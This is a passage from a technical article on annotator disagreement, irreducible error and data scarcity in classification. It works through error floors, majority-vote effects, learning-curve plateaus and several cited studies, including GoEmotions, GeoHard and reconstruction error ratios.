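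She argues partly from how common such variation is, citing a study of natural language inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its items. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives an example in which 100 annotators were told that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two thought it followed, 17 thought it might or might not be true, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 have a case, because what is generally true of technology need not be true of electronics, but it's harder to think of a case for the annotator who saw a contradiction.

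Plank also argues on practical grounds that dropping disputed items wastes data, and she cites evidence that training only on items with high agreement can produce worse classifiers. A classifier that learns from the whole spread of labels can also learn which items are doubtful. Xu, Santosh and Plank go further, arguing that datasets should preserve variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title) because it reflects the diversity of human values, whether or not it improves accuracy.

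Plank accepts that some disagreement is plain error, and says that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of separating errors from meaningful variation. The VariErr project, in which annotators later rejected some of their own explanations, found both in the same items. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, therefore treat observed variation as a mixture of signal and noise, and criticise work that assumes it is all one or the other. They also point out that people reason in a circle when they infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement as legitimate. Someone who starts by assuming that threat detection is objective could use the same labels to conclude that the annotators were careless.

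### Disagreement about chatbot responses

The dispute has practical consequences for chatbots. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to predict the choice. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of such judgements in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this count, annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, or just over 30% overall.

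The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and listed ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Among the other causes, formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. Xu, Santosh and Plank conclude that fewer than 25% of the disagreements should be put down to pure annotation error.

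That summary goes beyond the evidence. The "errors" are faults in the chatbot's responses, such as a false statement about an algorithm, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously than others. The list of causes has no category for misclicks or inattention, so the study could not have attributed a disagreement to either. A plausible reason for a disagreement also doesn't rule out carelessness, since two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format. The three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The study supports the narrower claim that most of the disputed pairs contain a difference that could divide careful people.

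It also shows that when developers ignore this, reward models prefer one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. Training a chatbot with such a model therefore rewards it about as much for following a contested preference as a shared one.

### The error floor

If one annotator drawn at random supplies the reference label for item $x$, a classifier that answers $c$ will differ from it with probability $1 - p(c \mid x)$. The best it can do is give the most popular answer, which leaves an error of

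$$e^*(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x).$$

For "You'll regret this", the error floor $e^*(x)$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Averaging $e^*(x)$ over all items gives the irreducible error. If 100 of the 1,000 invented messages are split 60/40 and the rest are clear, the irreducible error is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 4\%$, or about 40 misclassifications.

With two categories, $e^*(x)$ is the smaller of the two probabilities. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the floor by averaging the smaller probability over all items. This requires neither a classifier nor the items themselves. A hospital could, for example, estimate the floor from how confident doctors were in each diagnosis, without releasing patient records.

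The floor changes if the reference label is a majority vote. With three annotators and a 60/40 split, the majority says "threat" with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

so a classifier that answers "threat" is counted wrong 35.2% of the time. Larger panels lower the floor further:

| Annotators voting | Majority says "threat" | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
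| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

The message is just as ambiguous with 101 annotators as with one. A large panel makes the winning label predictable, but four annotators in ten would still reject it. If the split were exactly even, a larger panel would not make the winner any more predictable. The lowest possible error rate is therefore different for single labels and majority votes, so error rates scored against the two shouldn't be compared directly. Inoshita also considers scoring the classifier by comparing its stated probabilities with the spread of human labels. Under this method, a classifier that gives "threat" a probability of 0.6 gets the best possible score on this message.

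### Why annotator agreement is not a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a classifier can't agree with annotators more often than annotators agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

The 60/40 message shows why this is wrong. Two random annotators agree on it with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while a classifier that always answers "threat" agrees with a random annotator with probability 0.60. The same holds for any split, because

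$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)^2 \le \max_c p(c \mid x) \sum_c p(c \mid x) = \max_c p(c \mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that two annotators agree, and the right side is the accuracy of the best classifier. Variation in both annotators' answers lowers their agreement, but a classifier can give the most common answer every time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. A simple model was trained on 1,000 of their labels and tested on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model could still score higher when the two annotators had different standards, but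 it scored lower when they relied heavily enough on a second number that was not available to the model. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems whose scores were higher than the agreement between annotators.

The supposed ceiling can also fail when all the labels come from the same source. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes classifiers that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. The ceiling did not apply to TUAB, a widely used collection, because a single team had labelled it and a classifier could learn that team's judgement. The score did not depend on how often other experts would have agreed with the team.

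Low agreement among annotators is still a useful warning that a classifier may do poorly. In Richie and colleagues' simulations, agreement was correlated with the model's score ($r = 0.48$). In the Twitter study, the classifiers did barely better than chance on Albanian and Spanish, where the annotators hardly agreed with each other.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The error floor would be easy to calculate if all disagreement came from ambiguity. But the observed labels also contain mistakes, and with one label per item there is no way to tell how much of the variation is due to each.

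To see why, imagine 1,000 different messages in a slang that the analyst can't read. Each has one label, and there is no record of who gave it. The texts are the same in two possible worlds:

- **World A:** The annotators never slip, but every message is ambiguous. Of all careful readers, 70% would call it a threat and 30% would not.
- **World B:** Every message is plainly a threat to anyone who knows the slang, but 30% of the labels have been flipped at random.

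The argument then runs as follows:

1. In both worlds, each message has a 70% chance of the label "threat", independently of the others.
2. Every possible set of 1,000 labels is therefore equally probable in both worlds. A typical set has about 700 "threat" labels.
3. A method for estimating the irreducible error has nothing to work with except the texts and their labels.
4. So it must give the same answer in both worlds or, if it involves chance, the same answers equally often.
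5. The right answers differ. If annotators labelled carefully, the best classifier would still be counted wrong 30% of the time in World A, but never in World B.
6. No method can therefore be right in both.

The classifier's score can't distinguish the two worlds either. In both, the best classifier predicts "threat" every time and differs from about 300 labels. These differences come from ambiguity in World A and from label errors in World B. More messages would not help, since even with a million labels we would only have a more precise estimate of the 70%.

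An analyst may well be right that no competent team gets 30% of its labels wrong, but that judgment depends on knowledge about the team that isn't in the labels. Ushio and colleagues similarly argue that if the available probabilities may be distorted, no guarantee is possible for any estimate of the floor unless the analyst assumes something about the quality of those probabilities.

### Evidence that can break the tie

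Collecting more labels isn't enough by itself to tell the two worlds apart. If ten new annotators label each message, the average split is seven to three in both. Extra labels help when some messages are more ambiguous than others. If the ten annotators are unanimous on most messages and divided on a few, World B can't have a constant flip rate of 30%, because annotators would then be unanimous only about 3% of the time. However, World B could still produce this pattern if annotators slip more often on some messages than on others.

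Other evidence can do better, if certain assumptions hold:

| Evidence | Expected in World A | Expected in World B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people label the items again | They repeat their labels | They agree with themselves 58% of the time | Readings are settled, slips do not recur, and people have forgotten their first answers |
| The identity of each annotator | Nobody is unusually unreliable | Some people make many more slips than others | Careless people are careless on most items, and people differ in carelessness |
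| Explanations | Both labels have reasons that others accept | People disown the flipped labels | People give their real reasons and do not invent them afterwards |
| Adjudication by experts | The experts remain divided | The experts agree on "threat" | The experts share no blind spot and may accept both labels |

All of these assumptions can fail. If annotators in World A are themselves undecided and pick an answer on the spot, they will contradict themselves as often as the careless annotators in World B. If everyone in World B slips equally often, we learn little from knowing who gave each label. Adjudicators who have to choose a single label will make real ambiguity look like error.

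Another problem is that someone has to judge the explanations, and Chew and colleagues found that the VariErr judges differed widely in strictness. Xu, Santosh and Plank concede that explanations give context for disagreements but do not fully separate error from variation.

Another approach is to prevent careless mistakes by annotators. To estimate how ambiguous four educational coding tasks were, Xu and colleagues trained two experienced graduate students, gave them 40 balanced examples per task, and spread the work over two rounds to limit fatigue. They also asked the students how blurred the boundaries between neighbouring categories felt, and whether they confused categories further apart. The more careful the annotators are, the safer it is to treat their remaining disagreements as ambiguity. But two annotators may happen to share a reading that a third would dispute.

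### The bias from a few labels

Even without slips, items look less ambiguous than they are when each has only a few labels. Suppose three annotators label the 60/40 message. They are unanimous with probability $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$, and the estimated floor is then 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 1/3. The average estimate is $0.72 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.24$, although the true floor is 0.40. With a single label the estimate is always 0, and with 50 labels it averages about 0.395.

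Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias can only be downward, and that it shrinks much faster for clear items than for those near an even split. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, their formula limits the bias to 0.00276. An earlier formula gave a limit of 0.557, which made the estimate almost useless.

Some projects ask annotators or a language model for a probability instead of collecting many votes. These probabilities may be too confident or too cautious, and even probabilities that are right on average can misrepresent how ambiguous the items are. For example, if 20% of messages are threats, a program that gives every message a probability of 0.2 is right on average but makes every message look ambiguous. Ushio and colleagues show that a correction method called isotonic calibration recovers the error floor if there is enough data and the stated probabilities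 rank the items correctly. Their 2026 follow-up extends the analysis to probabilities that may rank the items incorrectly.

### A worked case: GoEmotions

Inoshita asks how much of a typical classifier's error is irreducible, using GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 short texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each text has an average of 3.41 annotators, whose identities are public. Inoshita groups the labels into seven classes.

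The analysis first divides each text's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the floor and the other's to score the classifier. If the same labels were used for both, their random quirks would affect the floor and the score together, and a classifier could appear to do better than is possible. Dividing the annotators leaves even fewer labels for each purpose. A text with three annotators has two for estimating the floor and one for scoring.

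A noise model then tries to remove the slips. It assumes that annotator $a$ reads text $i$ properly most of the time, but with probability $\varepsilon_a$ gives a label that has nothing to do with the text:

$$P(\text{label } c) = (1 - \varepsilon_a)\,\tilde{p}_i(c) + \varepsilon_a\,\nu(c).$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ is the text's true label distribution and $\nu$ is the distribution of careless answers, either uniform or proportional to label frequency. The model can estimate $\varepsilon_a$ because each annotator labels many texts and each text has several annotators, which makes it possible to detect an annotator who often disagrees with the others.

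The last step accounts for the small number of labels per text. In a simulation with a true floor of 0.261 and three labels per text, estimates from the raw label shares were 0.072 too low on average. NSB, a standard correction, overshot by 0.064. A third method, which also uses information from the other texts, was almost exactly right on average, but the simulated data fit its assumptions and real data may not.

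On the test texts, the classifier's error was 0.388. The most conservative estimate of the floor, which removes the estimated slips and makes no correction for the small number of labels, is 0.150. The irreducible share of the error is then

$$\frac{0.150}{0.388} \approx 0.39.$$

The other estimates are much higher:

| How the floor is estimated | Irreducible share of the error |
|---|---|
| Slips removed, no correction for few labels | about 0.38 |
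| Raw label shares | about 0.52 |
| Corrected for few labels | 0.90 to 1.03 |

So the same classifier, on the same texts, may have more than half of its error left to eliminate, or none. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier's error is below the floor, which is impossible if the floor is right. Inoshita takes such values as a sign that the floor is too high or that test labels have leaked into training, and doesn't claim that the classifier is superhuman.

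The only claim that holds under every choice of method is that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible. Inoshita repeated the conservative calculation with different settings for the noise model, different random divisions of the annotators, and a coarser set of four classes. The lowest result was 0.3375, which is why the figure is below 0.38.

This estimate is probably too low. In a simulation with realistic numbers of annotators, the noise model put slips at 37.5% of labels when the true rate was 21.2%, and it estimated the floor at 0.216 when the true value was 0.373. But the simulated slips were of the kind the model assumes. Real annotators in a hurry may confuse annoyance with anger, or take a sarcastic comment literally. Those mistakes depend on the text, so the model would count them as ambiguity, and with enough of them even 33% could be too high. This is the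 two-worlds problem again, and the model resolves it only by assuming what mistakes look like.

The noise model greatly changes the estimates for irony, which includes sarcasm. In a separate collection of texts labelled as ironic or not, an estimated quarter or so of the labels were slips, and accounting for them lowered the estimated floor from 0.206 to 0.139. For offensive language, the floor fell from 0.173 to 0.137. After the adjustment, irony looked about as ambiguous as offensive language, rather than considerably more so.

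The 33% share for GoEmotions also depends on the classifier, because a worse one makes more avoidable errors on top of the same floor. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024 given eight examples in its prompt, had an error of 0.526 and a conservative share of only 0.285.

The original classifier's error exceeds the floor of 0.150 by 0.238, or 238 texts in every 1,000. Inoshita calls this part reducible, but it has several possible causes. Some of it is probably ambiguity that the conservative estimate missed. Some must come from mistakes in the labels used for scoring, since the noise model cleans only the labels used for the floor. The rest is model error, and the calculation doesn't separate the effect of scarce data from the model's own limitations. Inoshita also tested a larger network, ModernBERT-large, whose error was almost the same at 0.386. Model size alone therefore doesn't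 seem to be the obstacle, but a larger network can't make up for examples missing from the training set.

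## Scarce data and varied classes

Some of the avoidable error on GoEmotions may come from too few training examples. An error on a clear, correctly labelled item is due to *data scarcity* if training the classifier on more correctly labelled examples of the same kind would fix it. To test this directly for the antifreeze message, someone would add more correctly labelled threats against animals, retrain the classifier, and see whether its answer changes.

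The definition needs a limit on how many more examples it allows, because almost any clear item becomes easy to classify once the model has trained on enough near-copies of it. A sensible limit is the number of examples the project could afford to collect.

The extra examples also have to be new. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, added images to the classes that a classifier found hard and removed easy images from the other classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding held-back real photographs narrowed the gap in average recall between hard and easy classes by about 4 percentage points. Recall is the share of a class's items that the classifier labels correctly. Copies of existing images, or blends of two of them, usually made less difference or none that was statistically significant.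 Part of the 4-point change came from lower recall in the easy classes, so it overstates the improvement in the hard ones.

Whether training data is scarce depends on the classifier as well as the amount of data. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained two classifiers to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. One was a pretrained language model, and the other only counted words and short strings of characters. With 143 training examples, the language model was about 21 percentage points more accurate, but with 2,818 the two were almost equally accurate. Many of the word counter's errors with 143 examples were therefore due to scarce data, while the language model could already handle those messages.

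### Why class size is a poor guide

Every class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, so unequal class sizes can't explain why Pukowski and Osmani's classifiers recognised 95% of the motorcycles and only 51% of the boys. Scarce data might explain it, if boys vary more than motorcycles and so need more examples. Ambiguity might too, because CIFAR-100 also has the classes "girl", "man", "woman" and "baby", and people may struggle to tell the five apart in a picture 32 pixels wide.

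Suppose the invented message classifier has 10,000 training examples of "not a threat", spread evenly across 500 dissimilar subgroups, such as match reports, recipes and song lyrics. Each subgroup then has 20 examples. If the classifier needs 50 examples to learn a subgroup, it has too few in every subgroup. A uniform class, such as delivery notices with nearly identical wording, may need only 50 examples in total.

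Within-class variance is a property of the class, so collecting more messages doesn't change it. Data is scarce when there are too few examples to cover that variance. With 25,000 harmless messages, there would be 50 for each subgroup, and the data would no longer be scarce, though the class would be just as varied.

Real subgroups are rarely equal in size, which makes learning much slower. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares the two situations. Suppose a classifier masters a subgroup as soon as it has seen one example, and subgroup $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all items. After $D$ random training examples, the chance that subgroup $k$ has not yet appeared is $(1-p_k)^D \approx e^{-p_k D}$, so the expected error is

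$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k\, e^{-p_k D}.$$

With $K$ equal subgroups, the error is $e^{-D/K}$, which falls exponentially with the sample size $D$. For 500 subgroups, it is 13.5% after 1,000 examples, 1.8% after 2,000 and 0.03% after 4,000. If a few subgroups are common and very many are rare, with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, the error falls as a power of the sample size, roughly as $D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$. For $\beta = 1$, it is about 2.2% after 1,000 examples and still 1.1% after 4,000, and each further halving takes four times as much data.

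Older research on machine learning calls the small subgroups "small disjuncts". *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) cites evidence that classification rules covering few training examples have a much higher error rate than rules covering many. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) reviews work showing that errors concentrate in small disjuncts even when the classes are the same size. In the experiments in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011), unequal class sizes had very little effect when the training set was large, because even the smaller class then had enough examples. An overall score can hide errors in small subgroups. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that standard measures favour the larger subgroups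 of a rare class.

### GeoHard

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GeoHard*, estimate how hard a class is from the position of its members in an embedding, without training a classifier. They compute an embedding for each text, compress it to two coordinates, and calculate two quantities for each class $k$. The first is its spread, which combines the variance of the coordinates into one number:

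$$H_{\text{intra}}(k) = \lVert \operatorname{Var}(z \mid y = k) \rVert_2.$$

Here $z$ is the compressed embedding. The second is the average distance from the class's centre $\mu_k$ to the centres of the other $K-1$ classes, with a minus sign so that closer classes count as harder:

$$H_{\text{inter}}(k) = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} \lVert \mu_k - \mu_i \rVert_1.$$

GeoHard adds a measure of how widely a class is spread to a measure of how close it lies to the other classes, so a widely spread class near the others gets a high score. The first measure is a variance and the second is based on a plain distance, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the embedding.

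Cai and colleagues tested the GeoHard score on five sentiment datasets and three natural language inference datasets, each with three classes cut to equal size. The "neutral" class was the hardest in all eight datasets for each of three trained models. On one set of film reviews, for example, a model's F1 was 83% for positive reviews, 76% for negative ones and 53% for neutral ones. The average correlation between GeoHard and the models' F1 scores had a magnitude of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for three methods that aggregate the difficulty of individual texts.

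These results are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation is computed from only three classes, and a score that always ranked "neutral" as the hardest class would do well on all eight collections. Four further collections, on topics and emotions, are a better test, and their correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 in the expected direction.

A more varied class needs more training examples. If the members of a class have standard deviation $\sigma$ along some dimension, the average of $n$ training examples typically misses the true centre by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A class with twice the standard deviation therefore needs four times as many examples for an equally accurate estimate of its centre. Cai and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the drop in their models' scores from training texts to new texts was largest for the neutral class.

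Closeness to other classes is harder to interpret. Neutral texts lie between positive and negative ones, and in the two collections with several labels per item, annotators also disagreed most about the neutral items. GeoHard adds this closeness to the spread, so a high score may reflect ambiguity that more data would not fix. The score also does not show whether a class already has enough data. It held up much better than a rival measure when Cai and colleagues computed it from 1% of the training texts, which means that it reflects the class itself rather than how much data is missing.

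GeoHard can help researchers decide whether to split a class. The sentiment dataset DynaSent divides "neutral" into texts with no sentiment and texts that mix praise with complaint. The original class scored −3.08 and the two new ones scored −3.41 and −4.26, where a lower score means an easier class. When Cai and colleagues instead split the original class at random, each half scored −0.71, much harder than the whole, because the two halves overlapped completely.

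### The learning-curve test

A *learning curve* shows how a classifier's error changes with the number of training examples. Analysts use it to estimate how much of the error more data would remove:

1. Set aside a fixed test set.
2. Draw random training subsets of growing size, for instance 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, each containing the smaller ones.
3. Train the same classifier on each subset, several times, because results vary by chance.
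4. Fit a curve to the average errors. A common choice is $\mathrm{err}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers to estimate.
5. Extend the curve to unlimited data, where the error levels off at the plateau $c$.

If the full training set has $N$ examples, more data of the same sort would remove the gap $\mathrm{err}(N) - c$ from the error and leave the plateau, $c$.

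In the third step, a smaller subset usually means fewer updates to the model as well as fewer examples, so some errors that seem to come from scarce data may come from too little training. Khan and Misri's model received 12 updates on the smallest subset and 160 on the full set. When they trained it on the smallest subset for about 160 updates, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and most of the 12.6-point gap to the full set remained.

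Wrong test labels raise the plateau because a classifier that has learned the task perfectly still disagrees with them. With two categories, suppose a share $\rho$ of the test labels is wrong, regardless of where the classifier errs. If its true error is $e$, the measured error is

$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e.$$

For example, a classifier that levels off at a true error of 2% appears to level off at 6.8% when 5% of the test labels are wrong. Ambiguity also raises the plateau, because more training data doesn't reduce the error it causes. Error from the model's limitations also remains at the plateau, so the curve can distinguish scarcity from the other causes but can't show which of those causes is responsible for the remaining error.

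Checking the labels can help narrow down the cause of a classifier's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of programs that detect when a caller speaking Tamil has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, although only one listener checked them. Its best model reaches 86.1%, so label errors can explain only about 3 of the 14 points it misses. The other 11 could come from scarce data, ambiguous pauses or the model.

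Wrong training labels can affect accuracy in the same way as a shortage of data. Khan and Misri replaced 20% of their 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5%, about the level reached with between 987 and 1,413 clean examples. When they instead used the most plausible wrong label for each example, accuracy fell to 79.4%, about the same as with 564 clean examples. Each figure comes from a single run, but the losses are several times larger than the differences between clean runs on the full set. A team whose labels contain errors of the second kind might pay for more data when correcting its existing labels would raise accuracy by about 7 points.

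### A worked fit

*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) measures the benefit of more labels and the disagreement among annotators. Students labelled webcam images from around Mount Fuji according to whether the view of the mountain was perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. The researchers trained a classifier on five nested subsets, repeated this with five random orderings of the images, and tested it on the same 3,720 images each time.

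| Training labels | Share of all labels | Exact accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 703 | 5% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| 1,405 | 10% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 3,513 | 25% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| 7,025 | 50% | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| 14,049 | 100% | 71.0% | 29.0% |

A quarter of the labels costs only 2.8 points of accuracy. Bible and colleagues did not estimate a plateau, but their averages allow a rough calculation. The last two doublings lowered the error by 2.0 and 0.8 points. Under the formula above, each doubling lowers the error by a constant fraction of the previous drop, here $0.8/2.0 = 0.4$. Further doublings would then remove 0.32 points, 0.13 points and so on, which adds up to

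$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.5.$$

The plateau would be at 28.5%, and data scarcity would account for about 2% of the errors ($0.5/29.0$).

That calculation uses only the last three sizes. A least-squares fit to all five gives approximately

$$\mathrm{err}(n) = 26.3 + 2.55\left(\frac{n}{14{,}049}\right)^{-0.53},$$

in percentage points. The plateau is now 26.3%, and scarcity's share rises to about 9%. If we set $b$ to 0.4 instead, the curve still passes within about a third of a point of every average, but the plateau drops to 24.4% and the share rises to 16%. So the data support "a small share", though not a precise figure.

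The plateau may be so high partly because the annotators disagreed. On images with several labels, pairs of annotators agreed exactly only 47% of the time. This figure understates agreement, because images received extra labels only after the first two conflicted. Counting just the first two labels, agreement was 58%. The person who supplied the reference labels for these images relabelled 232 images three months later and changed 54% of them. However, only 161 of the 232 had a visibility label both times. If the 54% counts the other 71 as changes, about a third of the 161 changed.

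Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories. Students chose "obscured" for 59% of the images that the reference annotator labelled "cloudy". When Bible and colleagues merged the categories into "good" (perfect or clear) and "poor" (cloudy or obscured), the students' agreement with the reference rose from 49% to 90%. The classifier's error rate also fell, from 29.0% to 10.3%, so about 64% of its errors confused perfect with clear or cloudy with obscured, where people also disagree. The main cause is therefore more likely to be blurred category boundaries than scarce data, but a model limitation can't be ruled out because the researchers tried only one family of networks.

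Comparing 71% with 47% does not show that the classifier is better than people. The agreement figures come from a different set of images, and 41% of the classifier's test images were "obscured", the category people label most consistently.

The mix of labels also mattered. A slightly older network reached 66.2% with 6,147 of the students' labels and 70.2% with all 14,049. Bible and colleagues' own learning curve suggests that the extra labels added little more than 1 point, though they attribute the gain to the number of labels. The smaller set also had different class proportions, which they had matched to an earlier training set. The change in proportions probably explains much of the rest of the gain. The share of cloudy images that the network recognised rose from 32% to 59%.

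### How far to trust a plateau

Khan and Misri fitted the same kind of curve to accuracy at seven training sizes, and it levelled off at 99.9%. They reject this result because a second language model gave different labels to 3.5% of the test examples. Agreement between labellers doesn't strictly limit a classifier's accuracy, but a classifier that matched 99.9% of the test labels would have to reproduce nearly all the disputed ones. Curves with the plateau fixed at 94%, 96% or 98% fitted almost as well. If the plateau is 94%, scarcity would account for about 54% of the errors the model makes when trained on the full training set. If it is 99.9%, scarcity would account for nearly all of them.

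A fit that converges isn't evidence that its plateau is right. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted the three-number formula to 1,648 curves of seven points each, and every fit converged. But with so few points, the formula can match all seven closely and still predict badly beyond the last one.

The formula also assumes that error always falls as data is added, but by less and less. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, checked this with 28 types of classifier on 265 spreadsheet-style datasets. About 14% of the curves broke the assumption by a statistically significant amount. In some, error rose to a peak before falling. In others, it rose with more data and did not recover, or dropped suddenly after a flat stretch. This happened in 1.5% of the curves for decision trees but 28% of those for a basic type of neural network. When the formulas were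 fitted to such curves, their squared errors were typically over ten times larger than on other curves. Sudden drops are a particular problem for the test, because the curve seems to have reached its plateau until the drop comes.

### One scarce kind of item

Even a reliable plateau in the learning curve reflects only average performance across all items. Suppose one in 5,000 of the invented messages threatens an animal. Doubling a training set of 10,000 would add about two such messages. The curve could therefore be almost flat while the classifier still got the antifreeze message wrong for lack of examples.

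A better test for this message is to vary the number of animal threats separately. *Representation Matters* (2021) proposes a formula for the error on a subgroup $g$ with $n_g$ training examples out of $n$ in total:

$$\mathrm{err}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p_g} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q_g} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks with more examples of the subgroup itself, the second shrinks with more examples of any kind, and $\delta_g$ does not shrink with either. We can therefore ask whether animal threats in particular are scarce, or whether more threats of any sort would help. However, the paper's fits leave out subgroups below a minimum size, which are the most likely to be short of data.

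The formula has five numbers to estimate for each subgroup. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that small changes in the fitting method or the choice of data points changed the estimates a great deal. For some subgroups, such as men and women in a collection of hospital data, a larger share of the training data did not reduce the error, so there was no downward curve to fit. If such a subgroup has a high error, a shortage of its own examples is unlikely to be the cause.

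Collecting new examples for each of the 100 misclassified messages would take a lot of work. The distance to an item's nearest neighbours is easier to measure and gives a hint of scarcity, though a rare item and a mislabelled one can look alike during training.

### Reconstruction error ratios

In 2024 Marks and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the effect of sample size without training the classifier at all. Their tool is the *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. They train a small one for each class, using the embeddings of that class's images. An autoencoder trained on frogs should rebuild the embedding of a frog more accurately than that of a truck. Let $\Delta^c(x)$ be the error when the autoencoder for class $c$ rebuilds image $x$. The *reconstruction error ratio* compares the image's labelled class $y$ with the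 best alternative:

$$\chi(x) = \frac{\Delta^{y}(x)}{\min_{c \neq y} \Delta^{c}(x)}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the labelled class fits best, while a ratio above 1 means another class fits better, perhaps because the label is wrong or the image lies near a boundary. The average over all images, $\overline{\chi}$, measures the whole collection's difficulty.

Across 19 image collections, this average had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the lowest published error rate. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Marks and colleagues excluded a collection of flower photographs, but 0.64 is the safer figure because they excluded the flowers after seeing that they did not fit.

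To find the effect of sample size, they trained the autoencoders on growing numbers of images per class and fitted the curve

$$\overline{\chi}_n = \frac{\overline{\chi}_\infty\, n^{1.808} + \gamma_1}{n^{1.808} + \gamma_2},$$

where $\overline{\chi}_\infty$ is the value for unlimited data and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are different for each collection. Only eight of the 19 collections had enough images per class for this. On the fitted curve for CIFAR-100, the ratio is about 0.960 with the available 500 images per class and levels off at 0.948. The difference of 0.012 is the estimated contribution of sample size. According to Marks and colleagues, what remains reflects ambiguity and complex boundaries, and nobody had explicitly separated the two parts before.

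A difference of 0.012 in a ratio cannot be reliably converted into a number of errors. The link between ratio and error rate comes from comparing different collections, and a correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. These limits also weaken Marks and colleagues' suggestion of using such curves to predict how much accuracy extra data would add. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) had already divided a classifier's own error into noise, bias and variance, which roughly correspond to irreducible, approximation and estimation error.

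The ratio also reflects how much data the autoencoders need, which may differ from how much the classifier needs. MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, has the lowest published error rate of the 19 collections, at 0.13%, yet its ratio for unlimited data is worse than those of three other collections. For two collections, of weeds and of aircraft, the ratio levels off slightly above 1. Taken literally, this means that even with unlimited data, the autoencoder for some wrong class would rebuild the average image slightly better than the autoencoder for the right class. Classifiers do far better, with a published accuracy of at least 71.7% on all 19 collections. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fails when the ratio crosses 1.

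In the post *How difficult is your dataset REALLY?*, Corso, one of the method's inventors, says that it needs only 100 labels per class and that its estimate is "surprisingly independent of the dataset size". If so, the estimate can hardly show whether a dataset is too small. But the fitted curve for CIFAR-100 suggests that the estimate does depend on size, since at 100 images per class the ratio has completed only about 15% of its eventual fall.

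Label noise and ambiguity also stay mixed together. Marks and colleagues estimate the noise in a collection by comparing two averages. In the first, $\chi_0$, they divide each image's rebuilding error under its labelled class by the typical error under the other classes. The second, $\chi_{\text{rand}}$, uses the best-fitting class instead of the labelled one. The estimated noise is

$$\eta \approx \frac{\chi_0 - \chi_{\text{rand}}}{1 - \chi_{\text{rand}}}.$$

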